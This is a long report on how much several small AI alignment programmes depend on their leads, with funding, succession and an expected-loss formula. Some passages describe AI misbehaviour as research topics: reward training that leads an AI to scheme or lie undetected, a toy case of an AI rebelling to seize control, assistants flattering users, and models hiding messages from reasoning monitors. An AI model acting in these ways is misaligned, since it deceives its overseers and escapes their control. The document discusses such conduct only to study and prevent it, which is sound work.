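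The experiments depend less on Thornley. Alexander Roman of New College of Florida and Christos Ziakas of Imperial College London are listed as equal contributors with him on the gridworld paper. Carissa Cullen, at Oxford, is the first and corresponding author of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, and Thornley is the last, which in machine learning usually indicates the supervisor. So other people probably did most of the practical work. The project began with help from the Future Impact Group and SPAR, the mentoring programme that also produced the first infra-Bayesian agent.

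The programme continued after Thornley changed employers. It began as his entry in a contest, the AI Alignment Awards. He developed it at Oxford, where the Global Priorities Institute issued his POST paper as a working paper in 2025. By April 2026, when the language-model results came out, he was at MIT, and in July he revised the POST paper for the third time. However, he kept working on the programme himself throughout, and Cullen and the others have yet to show that they would continue if he started working on something else.

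No independent group seems to have trained an agent with DReST yet, though researchers who test shutdown behaviour do know the work. *ShutdownMod*, an evaluation published in October 2026, cites three of Thornley's papers.

### Journals, models and an old forum post

Thornley has made the programme easier for others to take over by publishing in journals. In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley presents the shutdown problem to philosophers and decision theorists and argues that their training suits them to solving it. Many more people work in those fields than could take up infra-Bayesianism. Thorstad was able to restate the six assumptions behind Thornley's theorem, identify the one he thought weakest and explain why, all from the published article. Harms's formula, which appeared only in a forum post, never got such a careful check.

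A new group could also repeat the experiments without much help. The reward is one line of mathematics, anyone can download both language models, and Cullen and colleagues describe the training prompts in detail. Working code would save a successor some weeks, but they would lack other things that matter more.

Thornley's long forum post *The Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 update of his contest entry, still gives the fullest case that DReST can avoid the usual difficulties of training an AI to have good values. It describes a principle called Timestep Dominance as the core of the idea, whereas the 2025 paper relies on neutrality, so a newcomer would have to work out which of the older arguments still apply.

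The next theoretical step also depends on Thornley. Neutrality+ requires the agent to weigh earnings in a short run against earnings in a long one. He plans to set the exchange rate between them by training the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles. One reader, apparently a collaborator, couldn't work out how to build this into DReST and suggested a different reward. Thornley liked the suggestion and proposed discussing it the next day.

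## Brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes is looking for a reward that would make an AI kind and honest, and he is designing it for a type of AI that nobody has built. His aim is broader than that of Thornley's reward, which is meant only to stop an agent caring how long it runs. Byrnes began studying AGI safety in his free time in 2019 and later worked on it with grants, as he recounts in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California, has supported him since August 2022.

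Byrnes gives his reasons in a year-end review, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025). He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that this algorithm is more powerful than those behind language models. Nobody knows how it works yet, but he expects that someone will eventually work it out or invent something similar, and that the result will be AGI.

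### A learning system and its drives

A learning system needs a signal for which results are good. In Byrnes's account, people get this signal from a smaller, innate system centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. From birth, this system makes cake pleasant and burns painful. Wanting to visit a particular bakery is learned, and a child who gets cake there will soon want to go back.

Programmers would call the innate part a reward function. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how the world works, predicts which plans will bring reward and acts on the best one. Programmers would have to write the reward function themselves. At first they would probably use whatever produced impressive results, and if the AI misbehaved they would switch it off and try again. Byrnes thinks this will stop working, with catastrophic results, as AI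 approaches and passes human ability. He hopes that programmers who notice the problem in time will look for published advice, and he is trying to write it.

Byrnes has two approaches in mind, the first of which is to give an AI a desire directly. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (Byrnes, 2023), he imagines making the idea of the moon so appealing to someone that their plans and values gradually center on it. Programmers might do the same with an AI's concept of human flourishing. Byrnes now doubts that the desire would keep its meaning as the AI went on learning. He currently prefers the second approach, which is to base the reward function on the drives that lead people to care about one another.

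### How a friend's approval becomes a reward

The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so no gene can specify in advance which pattern of activity in a particular brain will come to mean "my friend is pleased with me". An innate circuit that rewards this thought must somehow recognise it. Byrnes proposed a mechanism in 2024, and he explains how it might carry over to AI in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026). Suppose a boy called Ben shows a drawing to his friend Zoe:

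1. Innate detectors in Ben's brain respond to Zoe's face and voice, and he pays attention to her.
2. Ben has often felt pleased himself. His brain has therefore been able to link his learned concept of pleasure to the bodily state that goes with it, and the link makes the concept recognisable to the innate circuit.
3. Zoe smiles. Ben understands that she is pleased, and for a moment his brain simulates her feeling.
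4. The circuit turns this into a reward. The reward is larger if Ben finds Zoe exciting, and it would become a penalty if he saw her as an enemy.
5. Zoe is pleased with Ben in particular, so he gets the reward when he does things she likes. He learns to want her approval.
6. Later, Ben draws alone and imagines her reaction. This is rewarding too, and he gradually comes to take pride in drawing well.

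Byrnes calls this Approval Reward. If Zoe is pleased about something unrelated to Ben, the same circuit produces Sympathy Reward, which makes him want his friends to be happy. With enemies, the circuit makes him enjoy their suffering and feel an urge to pick fights. Byrnes would prefer to leave these reactions out of an AI by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He isn't sure this is safe, because an AI that has never felt spite might be unable to simulate it in other people, and the third step depends on simulation.

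Byrnes worked out the circuit from general principles of neuroscience and then used it to explain everyday behaviour. This is weaker evidence than a recording from the relevant cells would be, since other circuits might explain the same behaviour.

Programmers could build the mechanism into an AI by giving it emotions of its own, or by letting it watch many videos of people, then searching inside it for its concepts of emotions and labelling them. Byrnes leans towards the second method, which would need the sort of tool that Wentworth and Lorell hope to make possible. People would then talk to the AI and react to its work, and programmers could use ordinary video recognition to choose whose reactions counted.

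### What could go wrong

An AI with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip, because its goal would be for people to feel pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes. Both rewards also depend on the AI recognising who counts as a person. People sometimes feel sorry for teddy bears or feel nothing for other people, and an AI could make either mistake on a much larger scale.

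Byrnes's greatest worry at the end of 2025 was that social instincts might work only among people of roughly equal power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligent AI could plan lies that nobody would discover. In *Notes*, he argues both sides at length and concludes that honesty can survive a large difference in power, but only if the AI acquires it in the right way.

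An AI that copied the people it admired would probably learn to seem honest, since that is enough to win approval. Byrnes has more hope for an AI that innately dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things. It would come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and Approval Reward would then make it proud of doing the same. He thinks he became scrupulously honest this way himself. He admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar, and one person's introspection is weak evidence for a claim about minds in general.

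The strengths of the two rewards also have to be right. Byrnes argues that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and a very weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between should be useful without being dangerous. But the lowest strength that does any good might already be too high to be safe. He accepts that his argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

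His favourite plan is to build a truth-seeking AI of this kind, ask it how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, and have people decide what to do. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse. One alternative is an assistant that is corrigible in a looser sense than Harms's, but he thinks it would tend to flatter its users.

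### The 2025 review and the work of 2026

Byrnes made rapid progress on neuroscience in 2024. In 2025 he turned to applying what he had learned to the alignment problem, work he compared to wading through waist-deep mud. He was proudest of better understanding how reinforcement learning could produce an agent that isn't ruthless. One post from that year argues that the usual rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible behaviour, lead to scheming. If trainers punish every lie they catch, for example, an AI can avoid punishment either by being honest or by lying more skilfully. Human social rewards are different because they depend on what a person is thinking.

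Another post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, uses Approval Reward to explain why many people find warnings about AI implausible. People tend to see kindness as natural and callous manipulation as a strange exception. Byrnes traces these intuitions to a drive that an AI would lack unless somebody built it in.

He wrote that both of his approaches had severe problems that might have no solution, and that he had no better ideas. For 2026, he planned to work towards a solution or a proof that none exists. A solution would include pseudocode (a program in outline) for reward functions and training environments, and ways to test parts of the plan in advance.

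After four months of work on this, he published two shorter posts and then *Notes*, which he says falls very far short of a worked-out plan with a test for each assumption. He next plans to explain differences in human personality by differences in the strength of innate drives. He wants to know which strengths lead some people to seek the truth and others to say whatever will please, before anyone chooses the strengths for an AI's drives.

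### Objections

Arb Research's entry on the programme names Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as a critic but doesn't describe his critique. A more obvious objection is that AGI may not be brain-like. Byrnes guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach what he calls AGI, though he conceded at the end of 2025 that they hadn't stopped yet. If he is wrong, much of his work on reward functions will have prepared for a kind of AI that wasn't the first one to worry about. He answers that researchers should prepare for several kinds of AGI, and that very few are preparing for this one. That is a good argument for paying one person to do the work, even if language models are more likely to lead to AGI.

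A commenter on *Notes* proposed training AIs to be risk-averse instead, citing a report by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could buy its honest help cheaply.

Byrnes replied with a toy example. An AI knows that another company may soon release a superintelligence that would destroy everyone, including the AI. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining control and preventing the disaster, collect $500 for advice that sounds good but won't work, or give honest advice, which people might reject. If people reject the honest advice, the AI gets nothing and the disaster happens. If they accept it, the AI survives with $500, which it values less than control of the world. Honest advice is therefore worse for the AI than rebellion unless people are more than 50% likely to accept it. Making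 the AI more cautious might only push it towards the useless advice, because that payment is certain.

The commenter admitted muddling some terms but stood by the proposal, suggesting that every company might adopt the training method and that a rebellion might have quite different odds. The example shows that risk aversion wouldn't be enough on its own in Byrnes's scenario, where a dangerous rival is always close behind. It is less convincing if developers have more time or can check the advice.

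### Byrnes's position at Astera

Byrnes has said in a talk that Astera employs him remotely. On its *Neuro-AI* page, the institute offers AI researchers unusually generous terms, with no requirement to raise money, make a profit or publish. The page does not mention Byrnes, but similar terms would suit a theorist who spends years on one question. When he thanked Astera and its co-founder Jed McCaleb at the end of 2025, he gave no end date for their support.

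In February 2026, McCaleb committed more than $1 billion over ten years to Astera's brain-inspired AGI research (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Byrnes's employer is therefore trying to build the kind of AI that he considers likely to cause human extinction, though if it succeeds, he will know the people who need his advice.

Byrnes says that a few Astera staff focus on safety, but that not all of his colleagues who are trying to build brain-like AGI share his view of the danger. Before George became Astera's head of AI, Byrnes wrote a post addressed to him about their disagreement. Astera also favours open publication, which could help other groups build the same system within months.

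Two days before George's appointment, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that the institute would run semi-independent divisions whose leaders have authority like a chief executive's. They wrote that the AGI division would build on current researchers' work and that they expected to keep changing the structure. Byrnes's income could therefore depend on one donor and on a manager who disagrees with him about why the work matters.

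### Who could continue the work

Seth Herd, whom Byrnes calls a coworker, knows the mechanism well. He found a critical mistake in a draft of the 2025 posts on Sympathy and Approval Reward, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote both. Harms's formula had no reader who knew it that well. But if Herd, like Byrnes, depends on Astera, a single decision there could remove both from the programme. Herd's own recent work is also mostly about language models with deliberation and memory.

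Arb Research names only Byrnes as a researcher under brain-like AGI safety, although its list of publications includes work by other people. Herd and Andreas Stuhlmüller have written about deliberate reasoning in AI, and Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead about a theory of emotion. These ideas are related to Byrnes's account of social drives but do not develop it. Jeremy Gillen, who helped change Harms's mind about CAST, is among the people who critique Byrnes's drafts. The programme has good critics, but apparently nobody else is developing its central mechanism.

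Neuroscientists could take over part of Byrnes's research. He suspects that separate groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle reactions to friends and to enemies, and an experimenter could look for them. He has published part of his neuroscience to-do list for readers who want to help. He finds this work easier than alignment because plenty of experimental evidence already exists and every question about the brain has an answer. However, a neuroscientist who found the circuit would have no professional reason to ask what it would do in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes has worked mainly on that question since 2025.

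A newcomer can learn the basics alone from Byrnes's introductory series, which has 15 posts and is also available as a 200-page PDF. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he says the revised series should take readers with no prior knowledge as far as the unsolved problems. The first post gives definitions and motivation, and the next six cover the neuroscience. Someone who finished the series could follow his later posts and choose a problem to work on.

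A successor to Byrnes would find it harder than a successor to Kosoy to tell whether they were making progress. Kosoy's successors could check a proof, but Byrnes's would have to judge whether a proposed drive fits the neuroscience, explains how people behave and would still work in an AI unlike any person. Byrnes makes these judgements from years of reading. His newest ideas are in *Notes*, which he calls excessively long and a big interconnected mess, and he is no longer sure he agrees with everything in one of his 2025 posts on how an AI's desires change as it learns. The pseudocode he planned for 2026 would help a successor more than another essay, because a programmer could try it in a small simulation and see whether the agent behaved as Byrnes predicted.

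## What happened elsewhere when a key person left

None of the five programmes has yet had to continue without its lead, so evidence about how they would fare has to come from other cases. Other small alignment programmes are the closest comparison, but few have clearly lost a lead. Researchers have studied many more departures in open-source software and the life sciences, where conditions are less similar.

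### Eleven small programmes a year later

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the edition before the one with the staffing estimates, gives "some names" for most of its entries. Fourteen entries name only one or two people. Three of those describe a company's safety work or a grant scheme: an Anthropic entry (Evan Hubinger and Monte MacDiarmid), an OpenAI team (Joshua Achiam) and a US National Science Foundation scheme (Dan Hendrycks and Sharon Li). The other eleven describe research programmes or small organisations with their own research aims.

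The table compares them with Arb Research's 2025 edition, which covers work through November 2025. A programme counts as continuing with a lead if at least one of the people named in 2024 took part in new work towards the same aim. If only other people did such work, it counts as continuing without the lead.

| Programme in 2024 | People named | New work by November 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
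| Computational mechanics (what a system must keep track of to predict the future) | Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | Several papers | Same leads |
| Causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) | Atticus Geiger | Papers with new co-authors | Same lead |
| AI tools for explaining AI systems | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Papers and software | Same leads |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel | Papers | Same leads |
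| Brain-like AGI safety | Steven Byrnes | Posts | Same lead |
| Latent adversarial training (disturbing a model's internal state to expose hidden behaviour) | Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | A closely related paper | Same leads |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (noticing when a model is working in an unusual way) | Nora Belrose, Erik Jenner | A paper by Belrose and two others | One of two leads |
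| Faithful chain of thought (keeping a model's written reasoning honest) | Daniel Kokotajlo | Many papers by other people | Without the lead |
| Cyborgism (training researchers to work closely with language models) | Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis | None found | Unclear |
| Leap (interpretability tools that work on many kinds of model) | Jessica Rumbelow, Robbie McCorkell | None found | Unclear |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (a fully formal goal for an AI) | Tamsin Leake, Julia Persson | None found | Unclear |

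Seven of the eleven programmes continued with at least one lead, one continued without its lead, and three showed no new work. Byrnes and Kosoy were still leading their programmes in 2026.

The programmes in the three unclear cases may still be active. *Methodology* describes the 2025 headings as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so a programme could lose its heading and continue. An entry called "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez" disappeared between the editions, but Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez each had a safety team at Anthropic in 2025. Latent adversarial training also lost its entry, but Casper and Hadfield-Menell had meanwhile co-written *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, which tests models by altering their weights or internal activity.

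Both editions also contain mistakes. The 2024 edition initially omitted Byrnes. In 2025, a commenter who appears to work at the consultancy AE Studio pointed out that the firm's entry included three nonexistent paper titles and an invented critique. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up, and the entry now has real titles. So a missing name is weak evidence that a programme has ended, and a listed title is good evidence of activity only if the paper exists.

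Funding doesn't explain which programmes continued. Among the programmes with no visible successor, Leap had $425,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023–4 and Leake and Persson's had $55,000, according to the 2024 edition. Among those that continued, Geiger's had $737,000 and Riechers and Shai's had $74,000.

In all seven programmes that continued with a lead, somebody who knew the work was still doing it, so the comparison mainly shows that leads tend to stay for another year. Between one and four of the eleven programmes had to do without their leads, depending on how many of the three unclear programmes have lost theirs. Even that range is uncertain, because a list of "some names" may leave out people who matter. The range also excludes natural abstractions and the two corrigibility programmes, whose entries name four or five people each. All three continued with the same leads.

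Only the work on faithful chain of thought clearly continued without the person named, Kokotajlo. He had proposed that one part of a model should do the reasoning and another should write the answer, with a paraphraser to stop the model hiding messages in its wording. The aim was to keep the reasoning faithful enough for people to monitor. By 2025, monitoring of this kind had its own entry, an estimated 10 to 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies already had a practical reason to read their models' reasoning, and many of the researchers would probably have studied it without Kokotajlo's proposal. It would be much harder to find other researchers to take up a question about Kosoy's physicalist agents.

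### What became of larger groups

A few larger alignment groups did lose their leaders or close. The 2024 edition lists MIRI's agent-foundations team in its "graveyard" of groups known to be inactive, but adds that some of those listed continued to work on alignment elsewhere. Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, who had all worked on agent foundations at MIRI, have work in the 2025 edition. Demski was studying how an agent could trust a modified version of itself, while Eisenstat's theory of concepts and a paper on causality that Garrabrant co-wrote both appear under natural abstractions. The researchers and many of their ideas remained in the field, but no longer in one group with a shared plan.

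The graveyard also lists the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an AI that could do alignment research. A reader objected that listing only the name was too kind. The reader wrote that the team had dissolved, its central figures Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left, and OpenAI no longer seemed to be producing new work of that sort. One of the compilers answered that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

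The same list names 14 people who had left OpenAI. At least five of them appear in the 2025 edition as safety researchers:

- Jan Leike had a team at Anthropic.
- Jacob Hilton was working on mathematical explanations of neural networks.
- Richard Ngo was developing a theory of agency.
- Ryan Lowe was studying how to align AI with human practices and institutions.
- Cullen O'Keefe had co-written a paper on AI agents that obey the law.

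A sixth, John Schulman, was helping to fund Transluce, the organisation behind Steinhardt and Schwettmann's tools. A departure can therefore harm the field much less than it harms the programme. But many people at several companies were able to continue automated alignment research. If Harms moved to a good job on another problem in the field, CAST might still end.

Programmes can also change while their leads are still there. Shard theory began as an account of how humans and AIs might form values out of many small influences on behaviour. The 2024 edition describes the theory's descendants as "more of an empirical ML agenda". One of these is gradient routing, a way of confining what a network learns to a chosen part of it. In 2025, gradient routing appeared among methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, while shard theory appeared only as a cross-reference under a different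 topic. Other researchers could use the technique without accepting the theory. Something similar might happen to Thornley's training method, which a company could adopt without caring about incomplete preferences.

Arb Research quotes Demski's recollection that research partners in AI safety often begin with a common project and slowly drift apart, until they go separate ways over a deep disagreement in matters of taste. He was writing about a happier period, when he and his colleagues had found common ground again. Nobody resigns when partners drift apart this way, so it may be hard to say when the programme lost its second lead.

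### Software projects that lost everyone

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Avelino and colleagues applied their algorithm for calculating truck factors to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and reported that 65% had a truck factor of one or two. By this measure, an alignment programme with one or two leads is in the same position as most popular open-source projects.

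They then asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the project's main authors, but only 53% of answers were at least partly positive about the truck factor itself. Developers could evidently accept that someone had written most of the code without believing the project would stall if that person left. Co-authorship would probably mislead funders in the same way if they used it to measure how much an alignment programme depends on its lead.

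*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects. In 315 of them (16%), all the developers who made up the truck factor had stopped contributing. New core developers took over 128 of those 315 projects (41%). These projects count as survivors whether or not the new developers followed the original plan.

The 41% figure is probably too high for software in general because every project in the sample was popular. A popular program has many users, some of whom can code. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed the people who had taken over projects, the most common motive was that they used the software themselves and needed bugs fixed that nobody else was fixing. Most also knew the project was in danger when they began contributing.

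The new maintainers' main difficulties were finding time and getting permission to change the official copy of the code. An alignment theorist's successor would also have trouble finding time but would hardly need permission, since anyone can work on new theorems about natural latents. However, very few people outside alignment use natural latents for anything. A programmer whose website depends on an abandoned library has to repair or replace it, but a mathematician who dislikes the state of infra-Bayesianism can work on something else.

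### When star scientists die

The effect of a departure on a field is hard to measure because people often leave when the work is already going badly. Economists have studied deaths instead. A sudden death is usually unrelated to how promising the research was, so a later fall in output is more likely to result from the loss.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the output of co-authors of 112 leading life scientists before and after the scientists died prematurely and unexpectedly. The co-authors' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and didn't recover. The loss depended more on how close a co-author's ideas were to the scientist's than on whether the two worked near each other. This suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt co-authors more than losing a shared laboratory or useful contacts.

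The 5% to 8% fall is an average across everything the co-authors published, including work that had little to do with the star, so it doesn't show how much of the star's own research they continued.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the small subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been active before dying prematurely, and compared them with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published nearly 9% more.

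The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been able to block anyone's grants or publications when they died, so outsiders had apparently stayed away by choice, perhaps because they didn't want to challenge the leading figure. But outsiders were less likely to enter if the star's collaborators still controlled funding or journals. This suggests that a lead's departure can be good for a subject even though it harms the lead's own approach.

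Studies of other kinds of researcher support the finding about collaborators. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records to follow American inventors after a co-inventor died. Eight years later, the survivors were earning 4% less, and their citation-weighted patents had fallen by 15%. Close-knit teams accounted for most of the effect. Wentworth's estimate of how much he depends on Lorell implies a far larger loss, which may be realistic for an unusually close partnership.

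Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, come closer to the alignment cases because they studied mathematicians who left by choice. Many mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Borjas and Doran measured what happened to those who stayed. Mathematicians who lost a very good collaborator tended to suffer, while those who had only worked on the same topics as the emigrants tended to benefit because they had less competition. Losing a collaborator can evidently harm people who do theoretical work, even when the collaborator is alive and can still correspond with them.

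### How far the comparisons apply

The life-science results depend on having plenty of outsiders. If outsiders publish 100 papers a year in a subfield, a rise of nearly 9% adds about nine papers, which could easily make up for what the collaborators no longer write. If outsiders publish only one paper a year, the same rise adds almost nothing. Kosoy's bandit problems could attract learning theorists, and neuroscientists might take an interest in Byrnes's proposed circuits, but CAST has hardly any outsiders who could increase their output.

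There is also little reason to think alignment leads are keeping rivals away. Thornley and Heitzig didn't have to wait for Harms to leave before pursuing different theories of corrigibility. A newcomer might hesitate to publish on natural abstractions without Wentworth's approval, but the shortage of trained people and paid positions looks like a much bigger obstacle.

Software has an advantage over most theories because a successor can run it. If a new maintainer's change crashes the program, the maintainer knows within minutes that something is wrong, and can often repair one part without understanding the rest. A new team repeating Thornley's experiments could similarly compare its results with the published figures. Proofs can give a successor to Kosoy some of the same assurance. But a successor to Wentworth would have no test for deciding which foothold to look for next. An error in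 Harms's formula also went uncorrected for 17 months, although anyone could have checked the algebra.

A programme should be more likely to survive a lead's move to another job than a lead's death, because a lead who changes jobs can give notice, write down which ideas failed and answer questions for a year or two afterwards. But leads who choose to leave may do so because they have lost faith in the programme, and a public change of mind could put off funders and successors. The only critique of cyborgism listed in the 2024 edition came from the programme's own side. If Janus and Dupuis did move on because of such doubts, the lack of new work might reflect a sensible decision rather than a loss.

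New contributors can take years to learn a subject, which is tolerable in cell biology but may be too slow for alignment if powerful AI arrives soon.

The 41% survival rate for popular software is therefore probably too optimistic for a whole alignment programme led by one or two people. Parts of a programme that researchers in another field already want, such as the work on robust bandits, could be considerably more likely to survive.

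## How to estimate the risk

The table below covers four abilities separately, because a person who can find a mistake in a proof may not know what to prove next, and a good explainer of the theory may not want to add to it. A name appears under an ability only if the person has publicly demonstrated it or something close to it, so some capable people are probably missing. Output means papers and substantial posts since October 2024 that develop the programme's own method.

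| | Infra-Bayesianism | Natural abstractions | Corrigibility as a singular target | Shutdownable agents | Brain-like AGI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Kosoy | Wentworth, Lorell | Harms | Thornley | Byrnes |
| Others who can state the open problems | Appel, Pathak | Chan, Lang, Jenner (as of 2023) | Potham | Cullen | Herd, probably |
| Others who can check an argument | Appel, Pathak, Matolcsi | Chan, Lang, Jenner (as of 2023) | Gillen, Wentworth | Petersen, Thorstad | Herd, Gillen |
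| Others who can extend a result | Appel, Pathak, Ogren | Nobody found | Potham | Petersen (theory), Cullen (experiments) | Nobody found |
| Others who can train a newcomer | Gelb, Rapoport | Nobody found | Nobody found | Nobody found | Nobody found |
| Output without a lead as author | 1 of 4 papers | 0 of 1 paper | 1 of 3 papers and posts | 0 of 3 papers and posts | None found on social drives |
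| Independent funders | 3 or 4 | 2 | None named; MIRI employs Harms | None named; MIT employs Thornley | 1 |

Every programme has someone besides its leads who can check an argument, but the only teachers in the table besides the leads are Gelb and Rapoport, who have mostly taught the basics of infra-Bayesianism. A newcomer to any of the other programmes would have to learn from the lead or the lead's writing.

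The leads are also some of one another's most careful readers. Byrnes wrote a long post about Kosoy's views in 2021, and in 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. LessWrong lists both posts under *Infra-Bayesianism*. If Byrnes or Wentworth left the field, Kosoy would lose one of the few outsiders interested in her work.

### Counting output and teachers

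The share of a programme's output produced without its lead depends heavily on what one counts. LessWrong lists 17 posts on infra-Bayesianism from the two years to 7 October 2026, and Kosoy had no part in at least 14 of them. Gelb wrote nine, including four appendices of proofs. By number of posts, others produce more than 80% of the work, but Kosoy is an author of three of the four papers.

LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, a similar list, has 12 posts from the same two years. At least nine are by people other than Wentworth and Lorell, six of them by Thane Ruthenis. But the list omits Wentworth and Lorell's latest yearly plan and both prize posts from 2025, and none of the nine appears to be a new theorem about natural latents. A funder who counted every post listed under the programme's name would conclude that the programme hardly needed its leads.

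The denominators in the table are also tiny. Only one recent work on corrigibility as a singular target doesn't have Harms as an author. It is a safety case by Potham, which Arb Research includes in its list of outputs. If Potham wrote one more, the share of recent works without Harms as an author would rise from a third to a half, even though the programme would depend on Harms as much as before.

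Introductions are a weak sign that a programme is gaining researchers. At least six people published introductions to infra-Bayesianism between 2021 and 2023, and none of their names appears on the papers of 2025 and 2026, although some of the names are pseudonyms. Gelb, who wrote the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, may be an exception. Her series starts with the motivation for the theory, goes through ordinary reinforcement learning and then generalises it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa, now refers beginners to Gelb's series instead of its own posts. It says that the old posts use obsolete notation but contain some results that nobody has covered elsewhere. A student could learn the subject from Gelb's series, but would still need someone to explain the results that exist only in the old notation.

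There is some direct evidence of how much time it takes to train someone in natural abstractions. Duleba, who has a deep background in software engineering, began studying alignment full time in January, working with Wentworth. She wrote that a few hours of his explanations gave her about a week of material, and that she had so far spent more time studying than thinking new thoughts (Duleba, 2026). At that rate, Wentworth could perhaps teach two or three people and still do his own research. But Duleba would run out of material if he stopped, and she couldn't yet replace him.

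Newcomers can sometimes identify an important open problem from the published work. Adragna, a fellow at Dovetail, asks which of the many natural latents in a set of data an advanced AI would learn. All dogs have something in common, but so do the dogs in any smaller group. Ten dogs form 1,013 different groups of two or more. It isn't obvious why an AI would learn "dog" and ignore nearly all the others, and finding out may take much longer than identifying the problem did.

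A funder could test some of these abilities with little effort by asking Kosoy and Appel each to list the five open problems they consider most important, without seeing the other's list. If the lists largely agreed, the funder would have stronger evidence than Appel's publications alone that he could succeed Kosoy. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because Appel might have a good plan of his own.

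### The calculation

Concentration risk is an expected loss, so it can be written as a product:

$$\text{expected loss} = V \times p \times (1 - s)$$

V is the programme's remaining value, p is the chance that all its leads leave during the period, and s is the survival share, the fraction of V that other people would still achieve without them.

The numbers in this example are invented. A programme has a remaining value of 100, each lead has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the period is three years and the survival share is 0.2. With one lead, the chance of departure is:

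$$p = 1 - 0.85^3 = 38.6\%$$

The expected loss is therefore 100 × 0.386 × 0.8, or 30.9.

Now suppose there are two leads, either could carry on alone, and their reasons for leaving are unrelated. The chance that both leave is 0.386 × 0.386, or 14.9%, so the second lead reduces the expected loss by more than 60%, to 11.9.

But if both leads live on one grant, and there is a 5% chance each year of losing it, the programme keeps a lead only if the grant lasts all three years and at least one of the two stays:

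$$p = 1 - 0.95^3 \times (1 - 0.149) = 27.0\%$$

The expected loss rises to 21.6. A 5% chance each year comes to 14.3% over three years, nearly the same as the chance that both leads would decide to leave for their own reasons.

The benefit of a second lead also disappears if the two can't work apart. The programme then stops when either of them leaves, which has a 62.3% chance of happening within three years, and the expected loss is 49.8, well above the figure for a single lead. Wentworth and Lorell are somewhere between leads who can work apart and leads who can't, since Wentworth could continue alone but much more slowly. The formula includes a loss only when everybody has gone, so it would understate the loss if Lorell left.

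It overstates the loss in other ways. A lead who leaves in the third year has already produced some of the 100, and the remaining member of a pair has time to look for a new partner. These corrections are probably smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

### Common causes

A common cause is one event that removes several people at once, such as the loss of the shared grant in the example. Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat have all relied on Jaan Tallinn's money. Duleba, Wentworth's student, was waiting to hear about an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. One donor's change of mind could therefore affect all four.

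Kosoy's group is better protected. Arb Research lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, ARIA and AISI as funders of the learning-theoretic agenda. ARIA and AISI are separate organisations, but both belong to the British government, and a new government might cut both in the same budget. A cautious funder would count them as one and a half sources of funding. Aryal and colleagues, who built the first infra-Bayesian agent, received all their funding through the SPAR mentoring programme and Kairos, neither of which pays for Kosoy's work. They could have finished their project even if Kosoy's grants had ended, and anyone can now download their code.

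People can also leave together for reasons other than money. A pair might fall out, or a company might hire them both. A proof that the central conjecture is false could persuade everyone to stop. If theorists came to believe that AGI was a year or two away, many might drop slow mathematical work at the same time. This risk affects all five programmes, so a funder who supports several of them has diversified less than the number of grants suggests.

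### Evidence and judgement

Of the eleven small programmes in Arb Research's 2024 list, between one and four (9% to 36%) were without their leads about a year later. The invented figure of 15% falls within that range. A funder can make a better estimate by asking when the lead's contract ends, whether the lead wants to stay and what other offers they have had. Funders also know best whether they intend to renew a grant.

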